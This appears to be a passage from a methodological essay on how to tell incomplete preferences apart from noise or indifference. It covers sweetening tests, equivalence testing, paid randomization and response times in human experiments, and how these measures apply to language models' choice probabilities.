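n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

When the sweetener is a tenth of the temperature, logit noise moves the choice probability from 0.500 to 0.525. Detecting that move takes about 3,100 choices if the tester already knows that the plain pair splits evenly. If she has to estimate both probabilities, she needs about 6,300 choices from each pair. A sweetener ten times as large moves the probability to 0.731, which takes only about 35 choices to detect. Making the sweetener bigger is usually much easier than collecting more data, but too large a sweetener will close a local gap.

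Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.02, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 2,400 choices.

Suppose a tester makes 400 offers and the agent takes mint with chips over pistachio 208 times, or 52 percent. This doesn't differ significantly from an even split, but it doesn't show that the chips had no effect, because a real shift to 55 percent could easily have produced the same count. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

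An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude every shift large enough to matter, though no statistical test can show that a shift is exactly zero. The tester chooses bounds in advance, say 0.48 and 0.52, and runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true probability is 0.48 or lower and one of the hypothesis that it is 0.52 or higher. If she rejects both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, she can claim that the probability lies between the bounds. Equivalently, the 90 percent confidence interval must lie inside the bounds. For the 400 offers, that interval runs from 0.479 to 0.561, so the result is inconclusive.

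Adapting Lakens's sample-size formula to a single proportion gives

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.02²,

or about 5,350 choices for an 80 percent chance of success when the true probability is exactly one half. With only 2,400 choices, the test would succeed about a quarter of the time.

A result can also be significantly different from one half and still fall within the bounds. If the agent takes mint with chips 5,080 times in 10,000 offers, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.500 to 0.516. With 40,000 offers and the same share, the interval narrows to between 0.504 and 0.512, which excludes one half but is well inside the bounds. The chips then have a real but very small effect, which is consistent with pair-specific noise but not with an agent that ignores chips when it picks.

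Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest that researchers choose bounds by asking what smallest difference would still support their theory. In a sweetening test, the relevant theory is the rival explanation, noise, so the tester should work out how far noise would shift the choice frequencies and set the bound no wider than that. But if the noise is specific to each pair of options, the shift it produces can be arbitrarily small.

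### Why finite data can't eliminate noise

If the tester knew that P(Y,X) and P(Y+,X) were both exactly one half, that would rule out noise of any finite size, provided the noise is symmetric around the true difference in utility and varies without breaks. This holds even if the noise differs from pair to pair. With such noise, a probability of exactly one half means equal utility, and plain mint and mint with chips can't both have the same utility as pistachio.

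One sweetener is enough for this contradiction. Exact halves at every sweetener would show in addition that no improvement of that kind settles the choice. (The customer whose mood swings between 5 points for mint and 5 points for pistachio escapes the argument because her tastes do have a break.)

Real data only put limits on a probability. Suppose they show that P(Y+,X) is at most 0.52. If the noise between the two options is logistic with scale d, the log-odds are ε/d, so

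ε/d ≤ ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.080, and therefore d ≥ 12.5ε.

The data exclude noise with a scale below 12.5 times the sweetener, but not larger noise. A hundred times as many choices might lower the limit to 0.502, which would raise the minimum noise scale to 125 times the sweetener. No finite number of choices can exclude every noise scale, so a defender of complete preferences can always reply that mint and pistachio are harder to compare than the test allowed for.

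If the agent takes mint with chips over plain mint 99 percent of the time, the log-odds for that pair are 4.6. Dividing this by 0.080 gives 57, so the agent can have a complete ranking only if the noise in comparing mint with pistachio is at least 57 times the noise in comparing the two kinds of mint. This ratio doesn't depend on the units used to measure the sweetener. For Tversky and Russo's rectangles, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.4.

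Larger sweeteners put more pressure on the noise explanation. Moderate utility requires distances to obey the triangle inequality. So if the agent keeps taking the sweetened mint over the plain one at least 99 percent of the time, then

log-odds(Y+,X) ≥ ε / [d(X,Y) + ε/4.6].

As ε grows, the right-hand side approaches 4.6, so the agent must eventually choose the sweetened mint over pistachio about 99 percent of the time. A curve that stays flat however large the sweetener gets is therefore incompatible with moderate utility. But every experiment has a largest sweetener, and a large enough d(X,Y) will keep the curve flat enough to fit the data up to that size.

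All of this assumes symmetric noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that choice frequencies reveal no preferences without some assumption about the shape of the noise, a result already well known to specialists. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her attitude to risk fluctuates, and she takes the ticket only 40 percent of the time. Yet the ticket's average utility is slightly higher, because she values it a great deal when she feels adventurous and dislikes it only moderately when she feels cautious. Anyone who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

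Economists have had this problem with real data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman of choices between risky options. Alternatives to expected utility theory did better than the theory itself when the analysis assumed that all choices were equally noisy, but not when it let the amount of noise vary. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) likewise concludes that one can't test expected utility theory on random choices without restricting or modeling the randomness.

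### The precedent of testing transitivity

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tested whether people's preferences are transitive. In 1969, Tversky reported an experiment in which eight people chose between five gambles, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it most of the time, and found that some people's majority choices formed a cycle.

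Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that such a circle can arise without anyone having intransitive preferences. In their example of a Condorcet paradox within one person, a dissertation adviser always chooses the nearest of three meeting places, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking of the places is transitive every day, but her majority choices over the three days form a circle.

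A majority circle can also arise by chance, especially when choices are close to even, and sweetening tests are particularly vulnerable to this. Suppose an agent with a gap is equally likely to choose pistachio or either kind of mint, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. With an odd number of trials for each pair, plain mint has a one-half chance of beating pistachio by majority, and pistachio has a one-half chance of beating mint with chips. The majorities therefore form a circle a quarter of the time, however long the experiment runs. In those cases, a tester who looked only at majorities would report intransitive preferences.

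Regenwetter and colleagues replace the majority rule with a mixture model, in which the person always has a transitive ranking without ties or gaps, but the ranking may vary from one moment to the next. For up to five options, choice probabilities fit this model if and only if, for every three options a, b and c, the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a add up to at least 1 and at most 2. Si applies the same two inequalities to pooled data.

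Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened participants made 20 choices from each pair in three sets of gambles. One participant had significant violations, in two of the three sets. To check that their test could detect violations, the researchers simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities spread evenly outside the range the model permits. The test rejected the model 76.6 percent of the time.

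That power is of little help in detecting preference gaps, because the gap pattern with even splits lies at the edge of the range the model permits. The test would seldom reject the model however many choices the agent made. The experiment also required participants to choose one gamble every time, which, as the researchers point out, imposes completeness on each answer. They think it unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference between gambles that involve complicated trade-offs. The mixture model's good fit is therefore evidence against intransitive preferences, but it doesn't show that the participants' preferences were complete.

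Their warning against counting violations also applies to a test with many sweeteners. One of Tversky's participants broke six inequalities, but by so little that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.34). Another broke only one, but the evidence against the model was somewhat stronger (p = 0.20). A tester who tries ten sweeteners should therefore fit the whole curve at once, so that large shifts count for more than small ones, rather than count how many sweeteners raised mint's share.

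Researchers disagree about what a good fit means for an individual. Ok and Tserenjigmid analyzed the choices of the 26 people in these two groups and found four whose majority choices were intransitive even though a random utility model fitted their choices. They don't think such a fit makes a person rational. Their example is a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to argue as a committed Republican or as a socialist on the same issues. Regenwetter and colleagues would count this as variability in preferences that are consistent at any one time.

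### Assumptions that make a verdict possible

If noise is equal across pairs, the test becomes decisive with modest amounts of data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that under this assumption, which economists call Fechnerian, P(Y+,X) < P(Y+,Y) is enough to show that X is better than Y. An even split between X and Y then contradicts that ranking. The assumption is reasonable when the tester knows how the agent works, for example if a program computes one score per option and always adds the same kind of noise. Otherwise she could check whether log-odds add up across many other pairs. These should resemble the pair she wants to judge, because an agent might be equally noisy about all ice creams but much noisier about careers.

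*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) describes an estimator that converges on the agent's true preference as noisy choices accumulate, even if the tester doesn't know the error rates. It relies on technical conditions and on "local strictness", which means roughly that whenever the agent finds one option at least as good as another, some arbitrarily small change to the pair creates a strict preference. Local strictness assumes that the agent has no discrimination threshold, so a tester can't use the estimator to find out whether there is one.

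A weaker assumption is a cap on how much noisier one pair can be than another. Suppose again that the agent takes mint with chips over plain mint 99 percent of the time. If the noise between mint and pistachio is at most 10 times as large, the log-odds against pistachio must be at least 0.46, so the agent must reject pistachio with a probability of at least 0.613. If the agent actually splits evenly, about 120 choices would give an 80 percent chance of excluding a probability that high. If the cap is 100 instead of 10, the minimum probability falls to 0.511 and the number of choices rises to about 11,700. The number of choices needed grows with the square of the cap, so the tester's justification for the cap matters a good deal.

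One way to estimate difficulty is to use comparisons that have a right answer, such as the rectangles, where a preference gap can't cause the errors. Another is to calculate it from the options' features, as Shubatt and Yang do. Both methods involve extrapolation, because someone who finds pistachio and mint very hard to compare may have a difficulty that no rectangles reproduce. A cap of 10 would be generous by the standard of the rectangles, but under elimination by aspects, the example of trips to Paris and Rome exceeds any cap if the bonus is small enough.

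The tester can also use sweeteners larger than any plausible noise, though this works only for a global gap or a wide local one. If a person wavers between two jobs when one pays a dollar more, noise in her comparison could easily explain it. If she still wavers when that job pays a million dollars more, noise could explain it only if it were worth many millions. The tester also has to show that adding more of the sweetener keeps adding value. A ton of chocolate chips isn't a thousand times as good as a kilogram, so a customer whose choice frequencies stay flat as the amount grows may just have had enough. Checking that she takes the larger amount over the smaller one helps, but an agent can reliably take an extra dollar that it barely values, so it is better to find out what else she would give up for the larger amount.

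Finally, the choices should come from one unchanged agent. Recording who made each choice rules out the possibility that the variation comes from different people, each with fixed tastes. If the tester has only pooled data, she needs to assume something about the types of people in the population. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) assumes that everyone shares one ranking but that people differ in how far apart two options must be before they can distinguish them. It shows that choice frequencies can then identify the share of each type. The model treats options that are too close as "incomparable or indifferent", so it doesn't separate incomparability from indifference.

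Repeated answers from one agent to the same question may also depend on each other, because the agent may remember its earlier answer or stay in the same mood. To limit this, Regenwetter and colleagues mixed in decoy gambles, waited at least five trials from the same set before repeating a pair, and randomized which side of the screen each gamble appeared on. Researchers who ignore this dependence can badly overstate their evidence. If 2,400 choices come from 24 days of 100 choices each, and choices on the same day have a correlation of only 0.05, they carry about as much information about a probability as 400 independent choices.

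Patterns over time can also help tell the explanations apart, because a customer who takes pistachio all day Monday and mint all day Tuesday is probably following a mood. But if each choice follows a new, random mood, the order of her choices is as random as a series of coin tosses. Every frequency the tester records can then be the same for her as for an agent with a preference gap.

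## Evidence from deferral, paid randomization and response times

Distinguishing random changes in preference from incomplete preferences requires observing more than which option a person chooses. Economists have told people in advance that a question will repeat, charged them for a coin flip, let them postpone a choice or pick several options at once, and timed their answers. Each method relies on an assumption about how an indifferent, noisy or undecided person would behave, and these assumptions are often less certain than the data.

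### Repeated questions announced in advance

If a customer switches flavors because her mood changes from week to week, she should give the same answer when the shopkeeper asks her three times within a minute. A customer who misjudges the flavors should also give the same answer each time, if she judges them only once. But a customer who switches on purpose can give different answers within that minute.

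Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered two lotteries. In some questions one lottery was clearly better, but in four "hard" ones neither was. One hard question offered an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56. The students first answered each question several times, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that the questions would repeat. The experimenters paid out only one of these rounds, chosen at random, so nobody could collect a portfolio of lotteries. A student could still randomize by choosing each lottery in some of the rounds.

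When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of the students switched at least once. When they knew about the repetitions, 71 percent still did, almost always on hard questions. Differences between people can account for Si's pooled snack data, but they can't explain this switching, because each student answered the same questions repeatedly. Higher stakes made little difference. When 26 students at another university answered one hard question three times for ten times as much money, 13 switched.

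The experimenters also asked the students why they had switched. Two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the answers, and they agreed on how to classify those of 52 students who had switched on announced repetitions. Of these, 41 said they had switched deliberately, six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none called it a mistake. About 70 percent of those who switched deliberately mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries.

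These results are hard to explain as simple mistakes, but they are weaker evidence against the other explanations. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model still fits if a new shock arrives at every question, even when the person knows that the questions are identical. They reject indifference because exact ties should be rare and because differences in expected utility explained little of the switching. But Dohmen and Gerasimou found ties among many of their most consistent subjects, and a student with a tie loses nothing by switching on purpose. One student whom the assistants counted as deliberate wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which could describe either a tie or a gap in preferences.

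### Paying to randomize

Paid randomization gives a sharper test of indifference. If pistachio and mint are equally good to the customer, a coin flip between them should be as good as either, so the customer has no reason to pay for the flip. This assumes betweenness, which means that if A is at least as good as B, any lottery between them is at least as good as B and no better than A. Expected utility theory satisfies betweenness, and so do several alternatives.

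In the experiment on repeated questions, students could sometimes pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer flip a coin, and 29 percent of them did so at least once. In *Indifference or indecisiveness: a strict discrimination*, Qiu and Ong (2017) let people choose the probabilities themselves and asked how much they would pay to use them. Most people randomized, and they offered more money when they felt more indecisive about a choice.

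In *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, Ong and Qiu (2023) applied the method to the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split €20, and the receiver either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. A receiver offered €4 may want the money but also want to refuse an unfair split. The 96 receivers first accepted or rejected each of 11 possible offers, then used a slider to set a probability of accepting each one. They then stated how much they would pay, up to €2, to have the slider setting replace their yes-or-no answer for one unequal offer drawn at random.

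Each extra euro makes accepting more attractive, so the list of offers is also a kind of sweetening test. A receiver with complete preferences that satisfy betweenness should randomize at no more than one offer, the one that leaves them indifferent between accepting and rejecting. But 83 of the 96 receivers randomized at two or more offers, and on average receivers randomized at about five. The mean probability of acceptance rose from 0.29 at €3 to 0.76 at €7. Of the 47 receivers who had randomized at the offer drawn for payment, 31 were willing to pay, compared with four of the other 49. Receivers who had set a probability between 40 and 60 percent were willing to pay the most, a median of €0.80, but there were only ten of them.

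*The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) describes a similar result from a 2023 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva. Subjects saw lists in which each row offered a choice between a sure payment and a different lottery. More than 70 percent randomized in two or more rows, although expected utility theory allows randomizing in at most one.

Willingness to pay is good evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show that the person's preferences have a gap. For the earlier agent, which scores pistachio at (3, 1) and mint at (1, 3), a coin flip between them has expected scores of (2, 2). That is worse than pistachio on one scale and better on the other. If the agent prefers an option only when it is no worse on either scale, it has no preference between the coin flip and pistachio, so it has no reason to pay. To explain why someone would pay, Ong and Qiu add a rule for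 settling such conflicts. Their receiver is cautious and judges every option by its lowest expected score, which makes pistachio and mint worth 1 each and the coin flip worth 2.

This cautious agent imitates a gap very closely. Suppose it can randomize by itself and takes mint with chips, which scores (1 + ε, 3 + ε), with probability p, and pistachio otherwise. Its expected scores are

3 − p(2 − ε) and 1 + p(2 + ε).

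While ε is below 2, raising p lowers the first score and raises the second, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, which is at p = 1/2 regardless of ε. The agent therefore splits evenly between pistachio and mint with any small amount of chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. A local gap produces the same frequencies. Yet the cautious rule gives every option and every lottery a single number, so the preferences the agent acts on are complete. Ong and Qiu describe their receivers as having incomplete underlying preferences but choosing according to complete ones. Someone who defines preference by behavior has no obvious reason to add the incomplete preferences.

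This agent values the even split at 2 + ε/2 and the better flavor alone at 1 + ε, so the most it would pay to randomize, in the same units, is the difference, 1 − ε/2. A tester can therefore check whether it pays less as the sweetener grows and stops paying at ε = 2, where it should begin to choose mint with chips every time.

People might also pay because they like unpredictability for its own sake. The agent with an entropy bonus would do this if it valued lotteries run by someone else in the same way as its own random choices. At a temperature of 1, with chips worth one unit, it would pay up to 0.313 units to randomize between mint with chips and plain mint instead of just taking the mint with chips. The students' choices favor hedging over a taste for randomness, because only 4 percent of them ever paid for a coin flip when one lottery dominated the other, compared with 24 percent on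 hard questions.

A refusal to pay is much less informative because, as Agranov and Ortoleva point out, a person who wants to randomize may be able to do it in her head for free.

### Deferring a choice or choosing several options

Another approach is to let people avoid choosing. An indifferent customer loses nothing by taking either flavor, so even a small fee for postponing should persuade her to choose now. A customer with a gap in her preferences might pay the fee, particularly if she hopes to find a reason to prefer one flavor.

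Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, let subjects in a lottery experiment avoid or defer the choice at every menu, at a small expected cost. Subjects seldom did so, and mostly when no lottery dominated the others or the lotteries were complicated. This is consistent with incomplete preferences, but people might also defer because they are tired or because a calculation is too hard. Infrequent deferral also doesn't show that incomplete preferences are rare, because deferring costs money and someone who can't rank two options can pick either without choosing a worse one.

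The option to defer may be more useful for making the remaining choices consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which people chose more consistently when they didn't have to choose. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that people's choices often become intransitive when they force themselves to choose between options they can't compare. Practice also helps, even without feedback. By the last round, the choices of 57.5 percent of the subjects fitted a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Some of the early inconsistency was therefore probably temporary, and a tester who offers a pair only once or twice could mistake it for a gap in the subject's preferences.

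A tester can let people choose more than one option instead of letting them choose nothing. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles of gift cards, and could select as many bundles from each as they liked. At the end the computer drew one menu. A subject who had selected everything on it received a random bundle from it plus £2.40. Anyone else made a final choice from the menu, and received £2.40 if they had selected that bundle earlier or £1.20 if they hadn't. Selecting a whole menu therefore risked getting an inferior bundle, unless all of them were equally good to the subject.

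Gerasimou then counted how many of each person's 50 decisions he had to delete before the rest fitted a ranking with ties. For 100 of the 138 subjects, 15 deletions or fewer were enough. The best-fitting rankings of 83 of these 100 contained at least one tie between different bundles. This suggests that indifference is common, but a gap could also show up as a tie in this analysis. Suppose a customer selects every flavor that no other flavor on the menu beats:

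- From pistachio and plain mint, she selects both.
- From pistachio and mint with chips, she selects both.
- From plain mint and mint with chips, she selects mint with chips.
- From all three, she selects pistachio and mint with chips.

No ranking with ties fits all four decisions. But if the choice between pistachio and plain mint is deleted, the rest fit a ranking in which pistachio and mint with chips are tied, both above plain mint. The analysis would then report one mistake and one tie for a customer who had neither. Only five of the subjects fitted a ranking without any deletions, so the same error could have occurred for many of the others.

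The payment rule also let subjects select several bundles to keep their options open. Someone who selected two bundles out of three could decide between them at the end without losing any money, so it made sense to select both if she thought she might change her mind. Subjects selected both bundles in 16 percent of the two-bundle menus and exactly two in 47 percent of the three-bundle menus. If they had selected only bundles that tied for best, the 47 percent could have been at most 29 percent, given how often they selected whole menus of two and three. Part of the excess may be ordinary inconsistency, but wanting to keep options open would also produce it.

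### An "either is fine" option when one answer is right

When someone selects both lotteries or asks for a coin flip, a tester can't check whether the lotteries are equally good for that person. Duffy and Smith avoided this problem by having 113 subjects compare pairs of lines of slightly different lengths. Subjects earned about 33 cents more for each extra pixel in the line they chose, and they knew that one line was always longer. In half of the 120 trials they had to choose a line, and in the other half they could also tell the computer to flip a coin.

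The longer line always paid more, so no two lines in a pair were worth the same, and they didn't differ in any other way that mattered. In the closest pair, one line was 240 pixels long and the other 239. Subjects who had to choose picked the longer one 49.7 percent of the time, and those who could ask for a coin flip did so in 105 of 565 trials. Even when the difference was 30 pixels, they asked for a coin flip in 12 of 565 trials. So people sometimes choose an "either is fine" option when they can't see which of two options is better.

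Subjects used the coin inconsistently. Each subject saw each pair five times with the coin available. In 518 cases, a subject used the coin at least once for a pair, but in only three of these did the subject use it all five times. A tester who asks once and treats "either is fine" as a report of a stable tie or gap would therefore often get a different answer by asking again. Risk-averse subjects also flipped the coin more often, so attitudes to risk, as well as difficulty, may affect the result.

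Duffy and Smith also describe a 2023 experiment by Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, in which people could bet on which of two rectangles was larger or randomize between the bets. Most randomized only if they thought the two bets were equally likely to win. Halevy and colleagues argue that incomplete preferences best explain the behavior of the rest. Those incomplete preferences would be between bets, though, and would come from doubt about the areas, which measuring the rectangles would remove.

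### Response times and mouse movements

In the drift diffusion model, a standard account of how people decide from noisy evidence, a person adds up signals about which option is better and stops when the total reaches a threshold. She takes longer and makes more errors when the options are close in value. If the same question comes straight back and she doesn't reconsider it, she should quickly repeat her answer. Someone who randomizes deliberately should also be slow at first and quick afterwards, but her answers should vary as she carries out her plan. On the hard questions in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students who were told a question would be repeated took a median of 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Many still switched answers, which looks more like following a plan than weighing the lotteries again each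 time.

Response times are less useful for telling a tie from a gap. The drift diffusion model predicts slow choices at a tie, but a conflict between two values could also slow someone down. Ong and Qiu's receivers took 13 to 27 percent longer over offers next to the point where they switched from rejecting to accepting. Duffy and Smith's subjects were slower when they asked for a coin flip than when they chose the wrong line, so a slow "either is fine" can come from a hard comparison that has a right answer.

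In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment on announced questions with 49 students and tracked their mouse movements. How far a path bends from a straight line to the chosen lottery is a common measure of conflict between the options. When the students knew about the repetitions, their paths became much straighter after the first answer. When the repetitions were far apart, the paths stayed equally curved. Curvature predicted switching, but response time did not after controlling for the difficulty of the question. Adamo and Coricelli conclude that most students randomized deliberately in both conditions, though a student who weighed the lotteries afresh each time might also draw equally curved paths on average. Twelve students switched even when one lottery dominated the other, and their erratic paths look more like error. A model of expected utility with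 errors fitted slightly better than a simple model of deliberate coin flipping, but they consider the comparison inconclusive.

### Using these measures on artificial agents

A tester can easily offer an artificial agent a coin flip, a delay or an "either is fine" option, because these tests record only choices. The results are harder to interpret than they are for people. People who pay to randomize seem to be hedging, but a program with incomplete preferences might just sample from its options and have no reason to pay for a coin flip, so its refusal wouldn't show that it was indifferent. The fee also has to be in something the program has learned to value. A program that never had a delay option in training may respond to one arbitrarily, and a language model that abstains may be imitating cautious human writing.

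Announcing repetitions works only if the agent remembers its last answer and its noise persists from one question to the next. A language model samples each answer anew, so it can answer two identical questions differently a second apart without planning to. Asking the model to explain its choice doesn't solve this, because it can write a fluent account of hedging whether or not hedging influenced the choice.

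Of the three kinds of evidence, response times depend most on human psychology. Many neural networks do the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, and nothing in them corresponds to a hand moving a mouse. For a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the length of the reasoning might substitute for response time. A tester would first have to show that the reasoning gets longer as questions get harder, using questions with right answers, such as the line-length questions.

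A tester can often restore a program to exactly the same starting state before each question, which no experimenter can do with a student. If the answers still vary, fatigue, learning and memory of earlier answers can't be the reason. The variation could still come from noise in the sampling, indifference or incomplete preferences.

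## Measurements on language models and trained agents

With a language model, a tester can often also eliminate sampling error by reading the choice probabilities directly. If the prompt asks for a single letter, A or B, the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters is the log-odds of A over B at a sampling temperature of 1. The tester can run the plain pair once and the sweetened pair once, then subtract one result from the other to measure a shift from 50 to 52.5 percent, which would take thousands of choices to detect in a customer.

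This works only when the answer is a single token and the developer lets the tester see the scores. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but had to sample proprietary models repeatedly. They also left out models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model may reach A on one run and B on the next, depending on its reasoning. Its choice probability is therefore an average over all the reasoning it might produce, which the tester has to estimate by sampling.

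Exact readings also raise a new problem. Two different prompts almost never give exactly the same scores, so any sweetener will move the log-odds by some amount, and so will replacing "mint" with "peppermint". The tester already knows that there will be a shift and needs to judge its size. A natural yardstick is the choice between mint with chips and plain mint:

S = [log-odds(Y+,X) − log-odds(Y,X)] / log-odds(Y+,Y).

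Under logit noise with a single temperature, log-odds add up, so S is 1. S is 0 for an agent that has a preference gap and ignores the chips when it picks. If the noise differs from pair to pair, and chips don't change how hard mint is to compare with pistachio, then 1/S is the ratio of the noise in comparing the flavors to the noise in comparing the two kinds of mint.

### What lowering the temperature does

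Changing the sampling temperature T rescales all the log-odds by the same factor, so it leaves S unchanged.

At temperature zero (T = 0), the model always chooses the option with the higher score, however small the difference. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 48.7 percent at T = 1, which is a log-odds of −0.052. It chooses that option 37 percent of the time at T = 0.1, about 0.5 percent at T = 0.01, and never at T = 0. A tester who sampled only at T = 0 would report a strict preference. This happens whether the near-tie came from noise, indifference or incomplete preferences, because every softmax policy becomes deterministic at T = 0 unless the top scores are exactly equal.

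So on the behavioral definition, whether a language model has a preference depends on a setting its user can change. If a developer sets the temperature to zero to get reproducible output, an agent trained to randomize would give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Several researchers have fitted utility functions to language models' choices. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models menus of financial assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. Among other properties, they tested for "completeness", which they defined as answering with one of the letters on the menu. This test doesn't measure preference gaps, because a model passes even if it keeps switching between A and B, and fails if it replies that it can't compare them.

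Buchanan and Foster estimate utilities on the assumption that a gap is impossible. They set an asset's utility to μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, β measures risk aversion, and R is the variance plus μ². They also assume that one unit of utility adds the same amount to the difference in scores on every menu, which amounts to equal noise for every pair. If a model had difficulty trading return against risk, its score differences would be smaller than the fitted utilities predict on menus that require a trade-off, and larger on menus where one asset is better in both respects. Buchanan and Foster attribute what the utility function doesn't explain to position bias or a misspecified model.

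Data of this kind could still reveal a gap. One of their illustrative menus pairs an asset that has a 5 percent return and a 10 percent standard deviation with one that has a 12 percent return and a 20 percent standard deviation. The two tie if β is about 1.67. If the tester then cuts the riskier asset's standard deviation to 19 percent, the fitted model predicts that the log-odds of choosing the improved asset will be the same whether the alternative is its old version or the safer asset. Much lower log-odds against the safer asset would be evidence of a gap or of pair-specific noise.

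The models did nearly perfectly on the tests of transitivity and continuity, but an agent with gaps in its preferences could also do well. The continuity test checks only that the log-odds cross zero somewhere as one asset gradually improves, and they would still cross zero after a long stretch of nearly even splits. Moving an asset to another position on the menu, or adding a third asset that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favored one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strengths of their preferences are not. Since S is a ratio of strengths, a tester should measure how much such irrelevant changes move the log-odds before interpreting a small shift.

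Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) allow for more kinds of error in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared good, such as preserving a common resource. Their utility function combines a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. Separate parameters capture short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, imprecise choice and occasional random lapses. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal play, and a utility-and-error model fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tasks did not consistently predict play in the games.

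This method also assumes complete preferences, because it merges all four concerns into one number. If a model had no settled way to weigh its own payoff against the environment, the fit would probably make it look imprecise or prone to lapses. The games are also poorly suited to detecting incomplete preferences. The best action depends on what the other player will do and on later rounds, so improving one action's payoff may change more than the value of that action.

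Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each outcome a utility and assumes that the probability of choosing the outcome with higher utility rises with the difference between the two. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices held out of the fit, ranging from 88.9 to 100 percent across models and topics.

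The ranking could still have gaps at that accuracy, although it looks like strong evidence of a complete ranking. If a model flipped a coin on every pair with a gap, and the fitted utilities predicted all its other choices, an accuracy of 94.4 percent would mean gaps in about 11 percent of pairs. The share could be higher if the model consistently favored one option in such pairs, because the fitted utilities could then predict those choices too. Zhou and Ackerman also fitted a separate ranking for each topic, so their rankings don't cover comparisons between, say, an animal species and a public policy, where gaps seem more likely. In the lives-saved questions, a tester could conveniently sweeten one option by having it save a few more people.

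In their main experiment, though, they told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6). Work done under a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8 percent of its comparisons. An outcome that a model reliably picks in a questionnaire may therefore not influence its behavior elsewhere, and a tester can't assume that it will work as a sweetener or a fee in a different kind of task.

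### Models seldom say that a comparison is undetermined

Asking a model whether it can rank two options would be simpler than a sweetening test. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested a related ability in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They described someone's preferences to four models and asked questions that the description didn't always answer. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions than on matched answerable ones, and in several settings they almost never recognized that there was no answer.

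When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four models nearly always ranked them by their single best item, even if the other bundle had 20 items and the winner had one. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. When the description ranked only some pairs of items, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give an answer even when the stated preferences didn't determine one. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake, declaring items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice answer helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the question had an answer. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

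The questions were about someone else's preferences, so the results don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. They do suggest why a model's judgment that options are comparable, or that they aren't, is weak evidence. A model that fills gaps with a rule such as "compare the best items", without saying so, would also choose consistently, and a tester who looked only at its choices would see no inconsistency to investigate.

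### Order, wording and persona

A model's answers can depend on which option comes first, how the question is worded and what character the prompt assigns it. Pooling answers across these variations has the same effect as pooling customers with different tastes.

Suppose one wording gives mint a log-odds of 6 over pistachio and another gives it −6. Adding chips to mint raises its log-odds by 3 under both wordings. The pooled choice rates are 50 percent for plain mint over pistachio, 52.4 percent for mint with chips over pistachio, and 95.3 percent for mint with chips over plain mint. S calculated from these pooled rates is 0.03, which looks like a gap. When calculated separately for each wording, S is exactly 1.

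The tester should compute the log-odds for each version of the prompt and compare pairs only within a version. For each wording, the tester should present the options in both orders, swap the letters A and B independently of the order, and average the log-odds rather than the probabilities. Each persona should be treated as a separate agent, because Abels and colleagues used persona prompts to give models 24 preference profiles, and the profiles produced distinguishable priorities.

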